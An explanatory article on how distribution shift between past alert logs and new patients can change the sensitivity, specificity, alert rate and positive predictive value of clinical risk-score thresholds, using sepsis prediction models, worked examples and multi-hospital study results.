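# Distribution shift in clinical alert data: why a threshold learned from six months of logs may fail on new patients

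## What an alert threshold is and what six months of logs contain

Many hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk of a dangerous event. The estimate is a number called the score, and the software notifies staff when the score is at or above the alert threshold. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI, most commonly to predict inpatients' health trajectories or risks, according to the federal office for health technology policy (ASTP, 2025).

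A vendor may suggest a starting threshold, but the hospital makes the final choice. It can check a few months of past records to see which patients each candidate threshold would have flagged. The chosen threshold then applies to new patients. If they differ from the earlier ones, or if the hospital now examines and treats people differently, the threshold may catch fewer cases or send more false alerts than the hospital expected from the records. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the data used to build a model or set a threshold and the data it later runs on. Past records can also be misleading without any shift, because an earlier threshold may have influenced which patients staff examined and treated.

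### From the patient's chart to the nurse's pager

Sepsis is the usual example. It accounts for most published reports of prediction models in live hospital use, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026). *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection", meaning that the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. No single test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so clinicians and researchers rely on criteria: a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points on SOFA, a scale that grades the failure of six organ systems. SOFA measures damage already present and is separate from the risk score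 that triggers an alert. More than 10% of patients who meet the criteria die in hospital.

The number of sepsis cases a hospital counts therefore depends on which criteria it uses. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 emergency visits and hospital stays at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a definition for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one that US regulators use for quality reporting. The criteria also change over time. An October 2025 revision of SOFA changed the criteria for all six organ systems, and according to *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, it may substantially alter sepsis detection.

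*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an early alert system for an emergency department. Staff entered clinical data as usual, and the data went to a separate computing environment. There, a naive Bayes statistical model estimated the probability of sepsis from the data available 60 minutes after the patient arrived. If the probability reached 0.05, the system paged and emailed the charge nurse, who decided what to do. The team had chosen this threshold in early 2009, after a review of charts from the previous three years. An estimate of 0.05 did not necessarily mean a 5% risk, because naive Bayes models tend to get the absolute level of risk wrong.

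Current systems score patients repeatedly. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the US health-record vendor Epic Systems, computes a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes for each patient in the emergency department or on the wards. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's count of 731 hospitals using this version in August 2025. With this model too, a higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

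Once a score crosses the threshold, the system may show a pop-up that the user must acknowledge, put the patient on a worklist, or page a response team. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international treatment guidelines, suggests that a team then gather at the bedside. Staff should take blood cultures, in which a laboratory looks for the infecting organism, and measure lactate, a marker of poor circulation. If sepsis is probable, they should give antibiotics, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is only possible, they have up to three hours to investigate first.

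Amusa and colleagues describe an early-warning score at two Duke University hospitals that set off 175,357 alerts in a year, more than 100 a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of them. A sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, sent each nurse fewer than two alerts a month, and staff acknowledged nearly all of them promptly. The two systems differ in more than volume, so the contrast does not prove that fewer alerts get more attention. But the threshold does determine how often alerts interrupt staff, so a hospital choosing one has to consider interruptions as well as missed cases.

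### One threshold, 10,000 admissions

Suppose a hospital has six months of records covering 10,000 admissions, and that 400 of these patients had sepsis. The hospital tries one threshold after another on the records, counting each admission once, and settles on a threshold that gives these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 240 | 1,152 | 1,392 |
| No alert | 160 | 8,448 | 8,608 |
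| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of patients who have or develop the event, here 4%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event who trigger an alert, which is 240 of 400, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event who trigger no alert, which is 8,448 of 9,600, or 88%. The alert rate is the number of alerts divided by the number of admissions, which is 1,392 of 10,000, or 13.9%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that precede the event, which is 240 of 1,392, or 17.2%.

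With $Se$ for sensitivity, $Sp$ for specificity and $\pi$ for the base rate, the same figures follow from two formulas:

$$\text{alert rate} = Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi) = 0.024 + 0.1152 = 0.1392$$

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se \cdot \pi}{\text{alert rate}} = \frac{0.024}{0.1392} = 0.172$$

The threshold flags 12% of the 9,600 patients without sepsis (a specificity of 88%) and 60% of the 400 patients with it (the sensitivity), so staff check nearly five patients without sepsis for each one who has it. At this hospital, that means seven or eight flagged admissions a day, one or two of them for patients with sepsis.

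These numbers are realistic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second Epic model at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Among 31,951 hospitalizations, the base rate was 3.3%, the sensitivity 62%, the specificity 87.6% and the PPV 14.5%.

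Two further measures, AUROC and calibration, describe the scores themselves and need no threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the event scores higher than a random patient without it. It is 0.5 for a useless model and 1 for one that ranks every such pair correctly. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, but no patient could then reach a threshold of 10%.

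Calibration matters for how a hospital may choose its threshold. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice should rest on medical grounds, by weighing the harm of a false alert against the benefit of a true one. If acting on a true alert does nine times as much good as acting on a false alert does harm, staff should act whenever the risk is at least 10%, because at 10% they expect nine false alerts for each true one. In general, a threshold $t$ corresponds to a harm-to-benefit ratio of $t/(1-t)$. This ratio applies to a patient right at the threshold, whereas the PPV averages over everyone above it. If the PPV is 17.2%, patients who barely trigger an alert usually have a risk below 17.2%.

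The reasoning works only if the score is a calibrated risk. The Epic score is not, so a hospital has to use past records to learn what risk a score of 9 or 25 corresponds to. Dutta and colleagues used their records to compare several rules for choosing a threshold. The rule that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity gave a threshold of 9, with a sensitivity of 82.4%, a PPV of 11.4% and an alert for 21.2% of encounters. Van Calster and colleagues object to that rule because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. A hospital could instead choose the threshold that gives the sensitivity it wants, or the number of alerts its nurses can handle. Each of these rules produces a learned threshold, whose meaning depends entirely on the records used to choose it.

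### Counting patients or counting predictions

The example hospital counts admissions, but its software, if it resembles Epic's, produces a score every 15 minutes, and a nurse sees alerts one at a time. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the same model on the same patients both ways and got very different results.

The patient-level analysis used one score per hospitalization, which was the highest score in the eight hours before onset if the patient developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay if not. The AUROC was 0.86. The prediction-level analysis took the highest score of the past two hours at every hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. This analysis gave an AUROC of 0.62, and the PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which means 24 false alerts for every true one instead of 6.

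Part of the gap comes from how the patient-level method selects scores. It uses the time of sepsis onset, which nobody knows at the bedside. It also drops any false alert that a sepsis patient set off more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis had shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with it), which left them little time to trigger a false alert. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the patient-level AUROC is biased upward and doesn't correspond to any decision a clinician faces.

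The 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues reported is not typical. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the AUROC per prediction was only 0.04 to 0.07 below the AUROC per encounter with a 12-hour window. At Mass General Brigham, with an eight-hour window, it was 0.89 per encounter and 0.84 per prediction. Those hospitals had all trained the model on their own patients, while Tufts ran the general version. Tuttle and colleagues also computed a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, which may account for some of the difference.

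The low PPV holds up better, and figures from Wong and colleagues help to explain it. Per encounter, the PPV at their four sites ranged from 13% to 26%. Per prediction, it was 3% to 5% if sepsis had to follow within 12 hours, but again 13% to 26% if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. Much of the drop therefore comes from the time limit, because many "false" alerts concern patients who develop sepsis later. Such an alert is useful if staff respond by putting the patient on a watchlist, which makes sense days ahead, but not if they respond by starting antibiotics.

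Hospitals also mute alerts to spare their staff, which changes the count again. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silence for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC per prediction dropped to 0.53, close to chance. They think this probably happened because an early false alert in a patient who later develops sepsis suppresses the alert that would have come in time. The 17.2% in the running example is a figure per admission, with no time limit and no muting, so a nurse who counted individual pop-ups could get a much lower one.

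### Three kinds of log

An alert log is the stored record of past scores, alerts, staff responses and outcomes. It is often incomplete, and the gaps determine which measures a hospital can compute.

The least informative kind of log records only the alerts that fired. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* uses such a log, with 1,243 firings of an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients. Users overrode 59.6% of them and picked a reason from a list, most often that they would repeat the measurement. This kind of log is good for studying how staff react to alerts. At the example hospital, it would have 1,392 rows, one per flagged admission. If someone looked up what happened to those patients, the hospital could calculate the PPV, but not the sensitivity or specificity, because the log omits the 160 missed sepsis patients and the 8,448 patients whom the system correctly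 did not flag. If the rows included scores, the hospital could test a higher threshold on this log, but not a lower one.

A fuller log contains every patient's scores, but outcomes only for the patients whom staff investigated. This problem is harder to notice because no entries are visibly missing. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had organ dysfunction, a culture of some body fluid, and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected would have had neither the culture nor the antibiotics, and would appear in the data as a patient without sepsis, a limit that Wong and colleagues acknowledge. The "sensitivity" calculated from such a log is the share of *recognized* cases that triggered an alert.

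The most informative log holds every score and an outcome for every patient. Hospitals usually get close to this by running the model in silent mode, storing its scores without showing them to staff. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* treats silent mode as a standard form of deployment, with evidence coming from a later comparison of scores and outcomes. Dutta and colleagues had a log of this kind covering almost six months, from March 17 to August 31, 2024. The software stored a score every 15 minutes, no clinician saw the scores, and the researchers then applied the same sepsis definitions to every encounter. However, two of their three definitions require that a doctor ordered cultures or antibiotics, and those orders depended on the doctor's own suspicions, though not on the alerts. An outcome that needs no test, such as death in hospital, comes closer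 to being known for everyone.

### The argument for trusting a learned threshold

The example hospital now wants to use its threshold for the next six months. It expects about 60% sensitivity, 88% specificity, an alert rate near 14% and a PPV near 17%, and it expects the threshold to remain a better choice than the alternatives it rejected. That expectation rests on five premises:

1. Future patients resemble past ones, both in case mix (their ages, illnesses, severity and routes of admission) and in how often they develop sepsis.
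2. The hospital will measure and treat future patients as it did past ones, so that a given score goes on meaning the same thing.
3. Six months hold enough data. What counts here is mostly the 400 sepsis cases, since the sensitivity depends on them alone.
4. Staff recorded outcomes whether or not an alert fired.
5. The alerts did not change the outcomes.

Distribution shift is the failure of premise 1 or 2. Its kinds differ by whether the patients' features, the base rate or the risk for given features has changed. Premise 3 can fail by chance in a small sample, even if nothing at the hospital changes. Premises 4 and 5 concern the log itself. If staff looked for sepsis mainly after an alert, or if early antibiotics prevented the organ failure that would have marked an alert as true, then the 60% and 88% figures were already wrong for the six months the log covers.

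## When a threshold keeps its meaning in a different population

On the example hospital's 10,000 past admissions, the threshold caught 60% of sepsis cases and flagged 13.9% of all patients. When the patients change, one of these figures may stay the same while the other shifts. Whether the threshold keeps its meaning depends on what has changed and on what the hospital wanted the threshold to achieve.

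### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $X$ stand for everything the software records about a patient, such as age, heart rate and lactate. Let $Y$ be 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. Then $P(X)$ describes the mix of patients, $P(Y=1)$ is the base rate, and $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ is the risk for a patient with particular features. $P(X \mid Y)$ describes what patients with sepsis, and patients without it, look like in the data. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use this kind of notation to separate three kinds of shift:

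- Covariate shift: $P(X)$ changes, but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same.
- Label shift: $P(Y)$ changes, but $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same.
- Concept shift: $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. (Dolin and colleagues call this concept drift and add that $P(X)$ stays the same.)

These overlap more than the list suggests. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y=1)\,P(Y=1)}{P(X)}$$

so under label shift the risk for a patient with given features changes too. A fever is weaker evidence of sepsis where sepsis is rare. But the hospital can calculate that new risk from the old one, whereas it can learn about other changes in risk only from new outcomes. It makes sense to keep the name concept shift for those other changes.

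It is often hard to tell which kind of shift a real case involves. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, Boulanger (2026) imagines moving a risk model from a general hospital to a heart center, where patients have higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. Boulanger calls this covariate shift and expects the scores to rise with no matching rise in events. But if the risk at each NT-proBNP level were the same in both places, an accurate model's higher scores would be correct, and more patients would deteriorate. If only the scores rise, a given level may indicate less risk at the heart center, which would be concept shift. Or the model may always have been wrong about patients with high levels, and the general hospital had too few of them for anyone to notice.

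Whether a threshold keeps its meaning can also depend on what the software records. Suppose a hospital begins to admit many nursing-home residents, some of whom have urinary catheters, which raise the risk of infection. If the software records catheters, and the risk for a patient with given recorded features is the same as before, the change is covariate shift. If it records only age and vital signs, the risk for an 80-year-old with given vital signs has gone up, and the same change is concept shift.

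Dolin and colleagues give seasonal flu as an example of label shift. The example fits software that detects flu, since more patients have flu in winter but their symptoms are much the same as at other times. For a sepsis alert, though, a flu wave may mainly bring in people with fever and a fast pulse who don't have sepsis. Patients without sepsis would then look sicker than before, so $P(X \mid Y=0)$ would change and this wouldn't be label shift, even if the base rate also changed.

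A new definition of sepsis causes concept shift, although it too can look like label shift. By Dutta and colleagues' counts, a hospital's base rate would fall by more than half if it switched from Sepsis-3 to the definition US regulators use for quality reporting. The patients and their features would stay the same, but the chance that a given record counts as sepsis would change. Under label shift, the features would have changed too, because fewer patients would look septic.

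Whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features gives some guidance on which shift to expect, as van Amsterdam argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024). In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so if a clinic sees more people with the disease and it affects each of them as before, the result is label shift. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC then stay the same, because they depend only on how features are distributed among patients with the disease and among those without it, but the predicted risks become miscalibrated. In prognosis, features such as age precede the outcome and help cause it, so a different mix of patients produces covariate shift. The model can then stay calibrated, but its AUROC usually changes.

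Van Amsterdam checked part of this against published data on cardiovascular models. Changes in AUROC between the original study and later ones had about eight times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the 1,170 later studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data contained no measure of calibration. Sepsis scores also combine features that contribute to sepsis, such as age and a weakened immune system, with features that result from it, such as fever and high lactate. A hospital therefore has no general reason to expect either $P(Y \mid X)$ or $P(X \mid Y)$ to stay the same in a different population.

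### What a lower base rate does to the alerts

With a base rate of $\pi$, a share $\pi \cdot Se$ of all patients set off a true alert and a share $(1-\pi)(1-Sp)$ set off a false one. The alert rate is the sum of the two, and the PPV is the first share divided by that sum. Dividing the first share by the second instead gives the odds that an alert is true:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{Se}{1-Sp} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

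At the example hospital, $Se/(1-Sp)$ is 0.60/0.12, or 5, so an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by five. With a base rate of 4%, the odds go from 1:24 to 5:24, which corresponds to the PPV of 17.2%.

The table shows the results per 10,000 admissions if the base rate halves to 2%, first under pure label shift and then with a fall in specificity as well.

| | Sepsis cases | True alerts | False alerts | Alert rate | PPV |
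|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 400 | 240 | 1,152 | 13.9% | 17.2% |
| Base rate 2% | 200 | 120 | 1,176 | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Base rate 2%, specificity 78% | 200 | 120 | 2,156 | 22.8% | 5.3% |

Under label shift the alert rate barely changes, because most alerts were already false and slightly more patients can now trigger a false one. A manager who tracks only the number of alerts would see about seven a day, much as before, but nurses would check nearly ten patients without sepsis for each one who has it, up from about five.

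A flu wave could produce the last row. If flu patients made up half of admissions, none of them developed sepsis, and about 32% of them triggered an alert, the base rate would halve and overall specificity would drop to 78%. Staff would check 18 patients without sepsis for each case. In this scenario, the alert rate would reveal the problem but not its cause.

The middle row depends on sensitivity and specificity staying fixed. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) disputes the common assumption that they are properties of the test itself. In its simple model, a person gets a disease if they have a cause that every case requires, plus either the marker or an alternative cause. The paper uses numbers that roughly fit a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, then makes all three causes more common, which raises the base rate from 10.9% to 17.6%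 and the true PPV from 30% to 40%. Carrying over the old PPV would give 30%. Keeping the old sensitivity and specificity and adjusting for the base rate would give 42.9%, which is too high because specificity fell from 80.4% to 78.2%.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose a third method, which attributes the change to all the causes together. Its estimate of 38.2% is the closest of the three to the true PPV, but it had an advantage because all the causes did change in this example. Adjusting for the base rate assumes that nothing else about the patients has changed, while carrying over the old PPV assumes that the same share of alerts will be correct.

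### Three rules for choosing a threshold

A hospital might choose its threshold to reach a target sensitivity, such as 60%. It lowers the threshold until 60% of past sepsis patients score at or above it, so the threshold depends only on those patients' scores.

A hospital with an alert budget ranks all patients and lowers the threshold until it has as many alerts as its staff can handle. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* for a score from 0 to 100 that predicts cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Based on earlier studies, they considered 3 to 10 alerts per 100 patient-days manageable, counting at most one per patient per day. In 34 months of records from a 708-bed South Korean hospital, thresholds from 23 to 39 met this budget, and they chose 29.

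They compared this with two statistical rules. One maximizes sensitivity plus specificity. The other maximizes F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{PPV} \cdot Se}{\text{PPV} + Se}$$

F1 is 1 if the alerts catch every case and nothing else, and close to 0 if either the PPV or the sensitivity is close to 0. The example hospital's threshold has an F1 of 0.27.

| Rule in Jang and colleagues | Threshold | Sensitivity | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Average warning time |
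|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity plus specificity | 15 | 78.3% | 19.2 | 255 minutes |
| Alert budget | 29 | 58.5% | 6.4 | 219 minutes |
| Highest F1 | 60 | 19.4% | 0.7 | 147 minutes |

So the same score on the same patients can produce 27 times as many alarms under one rule as under another. Jang and colleagues chose and evaluated the threshold of 29 on the same records, so the study doesn't show that it would stay within the budget later. They also left out patients with COVID-19 and those with do-not-resuscitate orders, who might set off alarms in daily use. Several authors work for AITRICS, which sells the score.

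One of their checks suggests that the threshold could easily exceed its alert budget. To compare their score with two older ones, they restricted the data to the moments when staff had recorded enough to compute all three. Although the hospital and the model were the same, the alert-budget threshold gave 9.7 alarms per 100 patient-days on this subset instead of 6.4, and the sensitivity fell to 52.4%.

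The remaining option is a risk cut-off based on harms and benefits, as Van Calster and colleagues recommend. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through an example about surgery for ovarian tumors. They estimate that 95 of 100 women with an undetected cancer die or suffer severe harm, against 15 of 100 with a detected one, so detection spares 80. Unneeded surgery severely harms 5 of 100 women without cancer. If $C$ is the harm of a false alarm and $B$ the benefit of a true one, the cut-off is

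$$t = \frac{C}{C+B} = \frac{5}{5+80} \approx 6\%$$

At a threshold of 6%, the model has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61%. Minimizing the number of errors in the data, which counts a missed cancer as no worse than an unneeded operation, gives a threshold of 31% and lowers the sensitivity to 88%.

Wynants and colleagues note that the best cut-off for a perfectly calibrated model depends only on harms and benefits, so a different base rate or mix of patients doesn't affect it. But the harms can change. For example, a false alarm does more harm where patients wait a long time for specialist care, because it delays treatment for someone who needs it.

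The next table shows what happens to each rule's aim if the hospital does not change the threshold. The last column assumes that the patients' features stay the same.

| Rule | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target sensitivity | May miss the target, because the mix of sepsis patients changes | Keeps the target | May miss the target |
| Alert budget | May break the budget | Alert rate changes, often only slightly | Keeps the budget, but PPV and sensitivity may change |
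| Risk cut-off | Keeps the balance of harm and benefit if the score is right for every patient profile | Loses it until the hospital corrects the risks for the new base rate | Loses it until the hospital learns the new risks from outcomes |

A hospital can also use new data to reset its threshold by the same rule. This is easiest with an alert budget, which needs scores but not outcomes, but it can put patients at risk. In the flu wave above, a hospital keeping its old alert rate of 13.9% would have to raise the threshold enough to remove about four in ten alerts, some of which would probably be true. A hospital keeping 60% sensitivity could leave the threshold unchanged, but its staff would have to handle an alert rate of 22.8%.

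### Calibration on average and for every patient profile

A calibrated score can become miscalibrated under covariate shift, even though no patient's risk changes, because patients with different risks can receive the same score. Suppose a score of 10% goes equally often to patients recovering from surgery, whose true risk is 5%, and to patients on chemotherapy, whose true risk is 15%. The two groups can be told apart from their records, but the model doesn't use that information properly. Of all the patients with this score, 10% develop sepsis, so the score passes a standard calibration check.

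Then the hospital expands its surgical wing, and surgical patients make up 80% of those with a score of 10%. The average risk at that score is now 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%, or 7%. If the hospital set its cut-off at 10% because alerts below that risk do more harm than good, alerts at this score now do more harm than good on average, as they always did for surgical patients. An influx of chemotherapy patients would instead have raised the average risk, to as much as 15%.

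A score $S$ has moderate calibration if, in the notation of *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, $P(Y=1 \mid S=r) = r$ for every value $r$ of the score. Strong calibration means that the predicted risk is right for every combination of features. The weakest standard, which *Calibration* describes as mean calibration, only compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate.

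Van Amsterdam proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated under covariate shift. He first defines perfect calibration in the moderate sense, but the proof uses the strong sense, which requires zero error for every patient profile in the original data. The proof also requires that the new population contain no profiles absent from the old one. These conditions are demanding. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, titled their abstract on the subject "strong calibration occurs only in utopia".

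Good decisions at a single cut-off don't require accurate risks far from it, as Flores, Smith and colleagues point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025). With a cut-off of 10%, a patient whose true risk is 40% triggers an alert whether the score is 25% or 40%. To be safe under any covariate shift, the score has to put every profile on the correct side of the cut-off, which it doesn't do for the surgical patients in the earlier example.

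### Correcting the risks for a new base rate

Label shift changes the risks themselves, so a score that was right for everyone at a base rate of 4% will be too high at 2%. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe a correction that doesn't require retraining the model. It follows from Bayes' rule in odds form:

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid X)}{P(Y=0 \mid X)} = \frac{P(X \mid Y=1)}{P(X \mid Y=0)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

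Label shift leaves the first fraction on the right as it was. So if the base rate goes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, every patient's odds change by the same factor:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

For a fall from 4% to 2%, the factor is (2/98)/(4/96), or about 0.49. A predicted risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 0.49 gives 0.122, or a risk of about 11%. Higher risks fall by a smaller proportion. For example, 80% becomes 66%.

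A hospital with a threshold of 10% could instead keep the scores unchanged and raise the threshold to 18.5%, because an old score of 18.5% now means a risk of 10%. If the hospital knows only that the base rate is between 2% and 4%, the right threshold on the old scale could be anywhere from 10% to 18.5%. Flores and colleagues conclude that in such a case the score must be well calibrated over the whole range.

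Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a related correction on 30 medical image tasks. They trained neural networks and then drew test sets in which the largest class outnumbered the smallest by up to ten to one. Thresholds tuned on balanced development data were no longer the best. Recalibrating the models with the new base rates kept the predicted risks accurate and reduced the average penalty for errors by 25%. Recalibration still worked when the researchers got the base rates slightly wrong. Temperature scaling, a common method, did not fix the problem because it divides every log-odds value by the same number, whereas a new base rate adds a constant to each.

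Godau and colleagues created their shift by drawing different proportions from the same pool of images, so patients with and without each disease looked the same as before. The correction requires this, but it may not hold in a real hospital. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) examines a benchmark for pneumonia in children, with thresholds chosen on one set of data and applied to an official test set. The best threshold for the test set would have raised the average of sensitivity and specificity by a further 0.083. A new base rate alone would not change which threshold is best on this measure, so the patients probably differed in other ways. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since a threshold chosen after seeing the test results will do a little better on them.

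The correction can be far off. In the flu wave, it lowers the example hospital's PPV from 17.2% to 9.3%, but the true PPV was 5.3% because specificity had also fallen.

The hospital may not even know its new base rate. Saerens and colleagues discuss an older method that amounts to solving the alert-rate formula for $\pi$:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{alert rate} - (1-Sp)}{Se - (1-Sp)}$$

Under pure label shift, this estimate is accurate. An alert rate of 12.96% gives a base rate of (0.1296 − 0.12)/0.48, or 2%. In the flu wave, the alert rate is 22.8%, and the same calculation gives a base rate of 22%, about eleven times the true one. The hospital would conclude that sepsis had become much more common, when its base rate had halved.

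Saerens and colleagues' own method starts from the old base rate, corrects each patient's risk, takes the average of the corrected risks as the new base rate, and repeats this until the estimate settles. They tested it on artificial data, using a model trained on equal numbers of both classes. When the true base rate was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% and the older one 18.1%. Even so, correcting with the 14.7% estimate raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true rate. Their method also depends on $P(X \mid Y)$ staying fixed, so a flu wave could make its estimate wrong too.

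### A calibrated score with a threshold of 0.72

Boulanger's study shows that a good score doesn't guarantee a sensible threshold. Boulanger used records from a Boston hospital to test a system that scores heart patients in intensive care every five minutes. The event to be predicted was the start of drugs that support the circulation, the start of mechanical ventilation, or death within the next 12 hours, and it followed 4.4% of the five-minute windows. The AUROC was 0.816, and predicted and observed risks differed by only 0.1 percentage points on average. Yet at the configured threshold of 0.72, the F1 was 0.078.

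If a score is calibrated, a threshold of 0.72 corresponds to a 72% chance of deterioration within 12 hours, and very few patients ever reach that level of risk. In one test, 621 of 160,748 windows reached the threshold, and the system caught 4.3% of the windows that came before an event. Boulanger warns that hospitals are unlikely to notice this kind of failure because they see only a system that rarely alerts.

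Boulanger says that nobody had fitted the 0.72 threshold to any cohort. It was a constant in the software's settings, wrongly labelled as the value with the highest F1. The result is therefore weak evidence about thresholds that hospitals learn from their own logs, even though Boulanger presents it as a threshold that did not transfer to another cohort. It does show that a hospital can't judge a threshold by AUROC and calibration.

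Boulanger also derived thresholds from the Boston records themselves. F1 was highest, at about 0.31, with a threshold of 0.153, where the system caught 35.2% of the windows before an event with a PPV of 27.9%. Reaching 90% sensitivity required a threshold of 0.023, which produced about 12 alerts for every true one. If a missed event is five times as harmful as a false alert, the risk cut-off is 1/(1+5), or about 0.17. This is close to the F1 threshold here, but the two can differ in other populations because F1 depends on the base rate. At the example hospital, halving the base rate lowers F1 from 0.27 to 0.16 with no change in sensitivity or specificity.

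Boulanger argues that every hospital has to derive its own threshold, because the right one depends on the local event rate, the distribution of scores and the costs. This is good advice for a threshold chosen to meet a target sensitivity, stay within an alert budget or maximize F1. It is too strong for a risk cut-off, because Boulanger's own formula for the threshold on a calibrated score contains only the costs. But the cut-off keeps its meaning only if the score is also calibrated for the new patients.

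Boulanger tested this by training the system on earlier admissions to the Boston hospital and applying it to the most recent ones, which had an event rate of 6.0%. The AUROC was 0.817, but the average gap between predicted and observed risks grew to 1.9 percentage points. Refitting the last calibration steps on the new patients' outcomes removed this gap. The gap was about as large as the 1.6-point rise in the event rate, as one would expect if the model were still predicting risks for the old base rate.

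## Changes in patient mix, between hospitals and over time

The case for keeping a learned threshold depends on future patients resembling past ones. Researchers have tested this by comparing hospitals that run the same software and by following single hospitals over several years. Differences between hospitals matter even for a hospital that uses only its own records, because its patients may change in similar ways when it opens a cancer ward or a nearby emergency department closes.

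### One target, four thresholds

Wong and colleagues tested the second Epic model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed a large academic hospital that takes complex cases. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients who cannot pay. The researchers applied the same Sepsis-3 criteria everywhere and found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

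| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alert rate | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

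The alert rates can be calculated from the other figures. The base rates leave out patients who had no usable score before their sepsis began. With those patients included, the base rates range from 2.2% to 7.1%.

To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have needed alerts for almost one encounter in five, and MetroHealth for one in twenty. No single threshold would have caught exactly that share at every system. Epic's recommended threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, which needed a threshold of 14 to reach 60%. At the other three systems, a threshold of 25 would have caught more than 60% but produced more false alerts than the table shows.

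The system with the highest AUROC did not have the highest PPV. An alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 15 at MetroHealth (0.60/0.04) and by only 5 at OHSU. But sepsis was more than three times as common at OHSU, so a larger share of its alerts were true.

Different base rates can't explain the different thresholds. Under pure label shift, the same threshold would have caught 60% of sepsis cases everywhere, so either the sepsis patients or the models must have differed.

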